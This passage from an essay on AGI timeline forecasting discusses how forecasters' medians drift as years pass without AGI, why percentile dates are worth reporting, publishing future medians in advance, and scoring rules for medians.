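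Two dates can also help separate drift from news. As of the start of 2025, Greenblatt put his 25% date for the same milestone in July 2028 and his median in January 2032. Later that year, both dates were about two years later than before. His original dates imply a hazard of 0.082 a year up to July 2028 and 0.116 from then until the median. If the hazard just after the median was also 0.116, a year without automation should have moved his median later by 0.082 ÷ 0.116, or 0.71 years. Drift therefore explains at most about eight and a half months of the two-year delay, and discouraging news or a change in his reasoning must explain the rest. The calculation is rough because Greenblatt partly reconstructed his earlier figures from memory and old comments.

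He also discloses, as forecasters rarely do, that the probabilities he states are closer to his own judgement than to his full view, which gives weight to what other experts think and has a somewhat later median. He leans towards his own judgement so that people don't defer to one another in a circle. A reader who wants to combine several forecasts needs to know whether each one already gives weight to other people's opinions, or they may count the same opinion several times.

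An early date and a median still leave out the later half of the distribution. Carl's and Una's 25% dates are nine months apart, but their 90% dates are 57 years apart. One participant in the discussion of Ord's essay therefore suggested publishing the 25%, 50% and 75% dates, perhaps adding the 5% and 95% dates. He pointed out that American universities report students' admission test scores this way and that families seem to understand them. Another participant thought three numbers would confuse more than 90% of the people he knew, and the two settled on something like the 25% and 75% dates alone. That may be the best choice for a general audience, because a range without a midpoint gives listeners no single year to treat as a deadline.

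Scott Alexander uses the three-number form in *My AI Opinions* to estimate how long AI will take to go from human-level to superhuman. His median for that wait is shorter than his median for the time human-level AI will need to spread through society, so he expects superhuman AI to come first in most cases. Medians alone don't guarantee this, though it does follow if the two waits are independent and both log-normal. Suppose the wait for superhuman AI has a 51% chance of being 3 years and a 49% chance of being 10, while the wait for human-level AI to spread has a 49% chance of being 1 year and a 51% chance of being 4. The medians are 3 and 4 years, but if the waits are independent, superhuman AI comes first only 26% of the time.

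Publishing the full distribution solves all these problems for readers willing to do the arithmetic, because it is the only one of these proposals from which they can calculate every other figure. Forecasters who use a computer model already have the distribution. Other forecasters would have to form an opinion on hundreds of separate years, and most readers will still want a summary.

Ord thinks a policymaker who properly understood Kokotajlo's curve would conclude that he had "no idea when it will happen". On that curve, AGI could arrive next year or six presidential terms from now, with a one in five chance that it falls outside that range. Ord admits this understates the information in the curve, but considers it a much better summary than "4 years". When a reader asked how to explain such a forecast to ordinary people, he suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out AGI before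 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040.

This is clear and hard to misquote, but Nora, Carl and Una could all agree to it. "Can't rule out" covers both Nora's 6% and Una's 23%, and "probably" covers both Una's 57% before 2040 and Nora's 72%. Adding numbers would make the statement only slightly longer. Carl could say that AGI has about a one in five chance of arriving before 2030 and a three in five chance of arriving before 2040.

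### Publishing future medians in advance

A forecaster can also prepare her listeners for drift. Along with her median, she can publish the medians she will state on later dates if AGI hasn't arrived and she has seen no other news. Carl's statement at the end of 2026 would read:

> My median is the end of 2036. If AGI has not arrived and there is no other news, my median will be the end of 2037 when 2027 ends, the end of 2039 when 2029 ends, the end of 2041 when 2031 ends, and the end of 2046 when 2036 ends.

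Nora's would be quite different:

> My median is February 2037. If there is no AGI and no other news, it will move to March 2037 when 2027 ends, July 2037 when 2029 ends, the end of 2037 when 2031 ends, and May 2040 when 2036 ends.

Suppose 2029 ends without AGI, and Carl and Nora both announce a median at the end of 2038. A newspaper could report that each had pushed back their median by about two years. Their schedules would show that Carl's median is a year earlier than he had said it would be, so the news since 2026 has encouraged him, while Nora's is a year and a half later than she had said, so the news has discouraged her. Both should then publish new schedules, since news can change how fast a median will drift as well as its current date.

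Forecasters who publish a 75% date have already given part of such a schedule, because that date becomes the new median if the original median date passes without AGI. Carl's 75% date is the end of 2046, so that is the median he will give at the end of 2036 if AGI has not arrived. Similarly, if a forecaster's 10% date passes without AGI, her new median should be her original 55% date, because 55% is halfway between 10% and 100%.

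"No other news" has to mean that progress went about as expected for a year without AGI, since most forecasters would consider a year of no AI progress very bad news. A forecaster could make this easier to check by stating what she expects, as Kokotajlo did when he said what growth in AI revenue would move his dates. Otherwise, she could later describe almost any year as good or bad news to justify the date she wanted to give.

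No forecaster or platform seems to have published a schedule like this. Metaculus and the AI Futures Project publish enough of their distributions for readers to work out parts of one. The closest thing to a direct statement is an informal remark on LessWrong by someone whose median was between 2030 and 2032. He expected that if transformative AI hadn't arrived by 2028, he would still think it was only a few years away, unless the reason for the delay also ruled out the next few years.

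An early schedule from Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, would have been useful. A participant in the discussion of *AGI x-risk timelines* observed in 2022 that Legg had kept his 50% date at 2028 since 2009. If he had started with a constant hazard, his schedule would have reached 2041 by 2022, so keeping 2028 would have required enough encouraging news to bring the date forward 13 years. If he had started with a bell curve centred on 2028 with a standard deviation of five years, his schedule would have moved by less than a year, and he would have needed hardly any news to keep the same date.

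### Why keep the median?

The median is a single number, and most published forecasts include one, so readers can compare it with other people's forecasts and with older ones. When the AI Futures Project compiled the history of its members' views, it used medians because it had the most past data for those. A forecaster who published only the date by which she gives AGI a 10% chance, or only the chance of AGI within three years, would lose that comparison.

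Other people can also score a median, provided the forecaster knows beforehand that they want one. Otherwise, an expert can score worse than someone who ignores the evidence. In Gneiting's simulation, forecasters predicted a volatile share price 100,000 times. One knew exactly how the price was generated and always gave its mean. Another ignored the evidence and always predicted the same very low value. The expert's average absolute error was 0.97, slightly worse than the other forecaster's 0.96. When the expert gave medians instead, her error fell to 0.86.

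The same method works for any percentile date if the penalties for early and late dates differ in the right proportion. But Gneiting could not say whether any scoring rule exactly rewards a forecaster for stating her mode, or most likely year, although a rule that rewards any date within a short distance of the outcome comes close. This is another reason to prefer the median.

Scoring can also allow for AGI never arriving. The absolute error would then be infinite, so a judge can treat any arrival after 2100, or none, as an arrival in 2100. A forecaster whose median is before 2100 still does best on average by stating that median, because this rule belongs to the family that Gneiting proves suitable for percentiles.

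*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) warns that the ranking of two forecasters can still depend on which suitable scoring rule the judge picks, because real forecasters don't make ideal use of their information. The paper proposes checking whether one forecaster does better under every rule in a simple basic set. If she does, she also does better under all the suitable rules. That comparison needs average scores over many forecasts, and AGI's arrival is a single event. Forecasters who want their medians tested before AGI arrives would also have to give medians for many nearer milestones, such as AI revenue, benchmark scores and the length of tasks that AI agents can complete.
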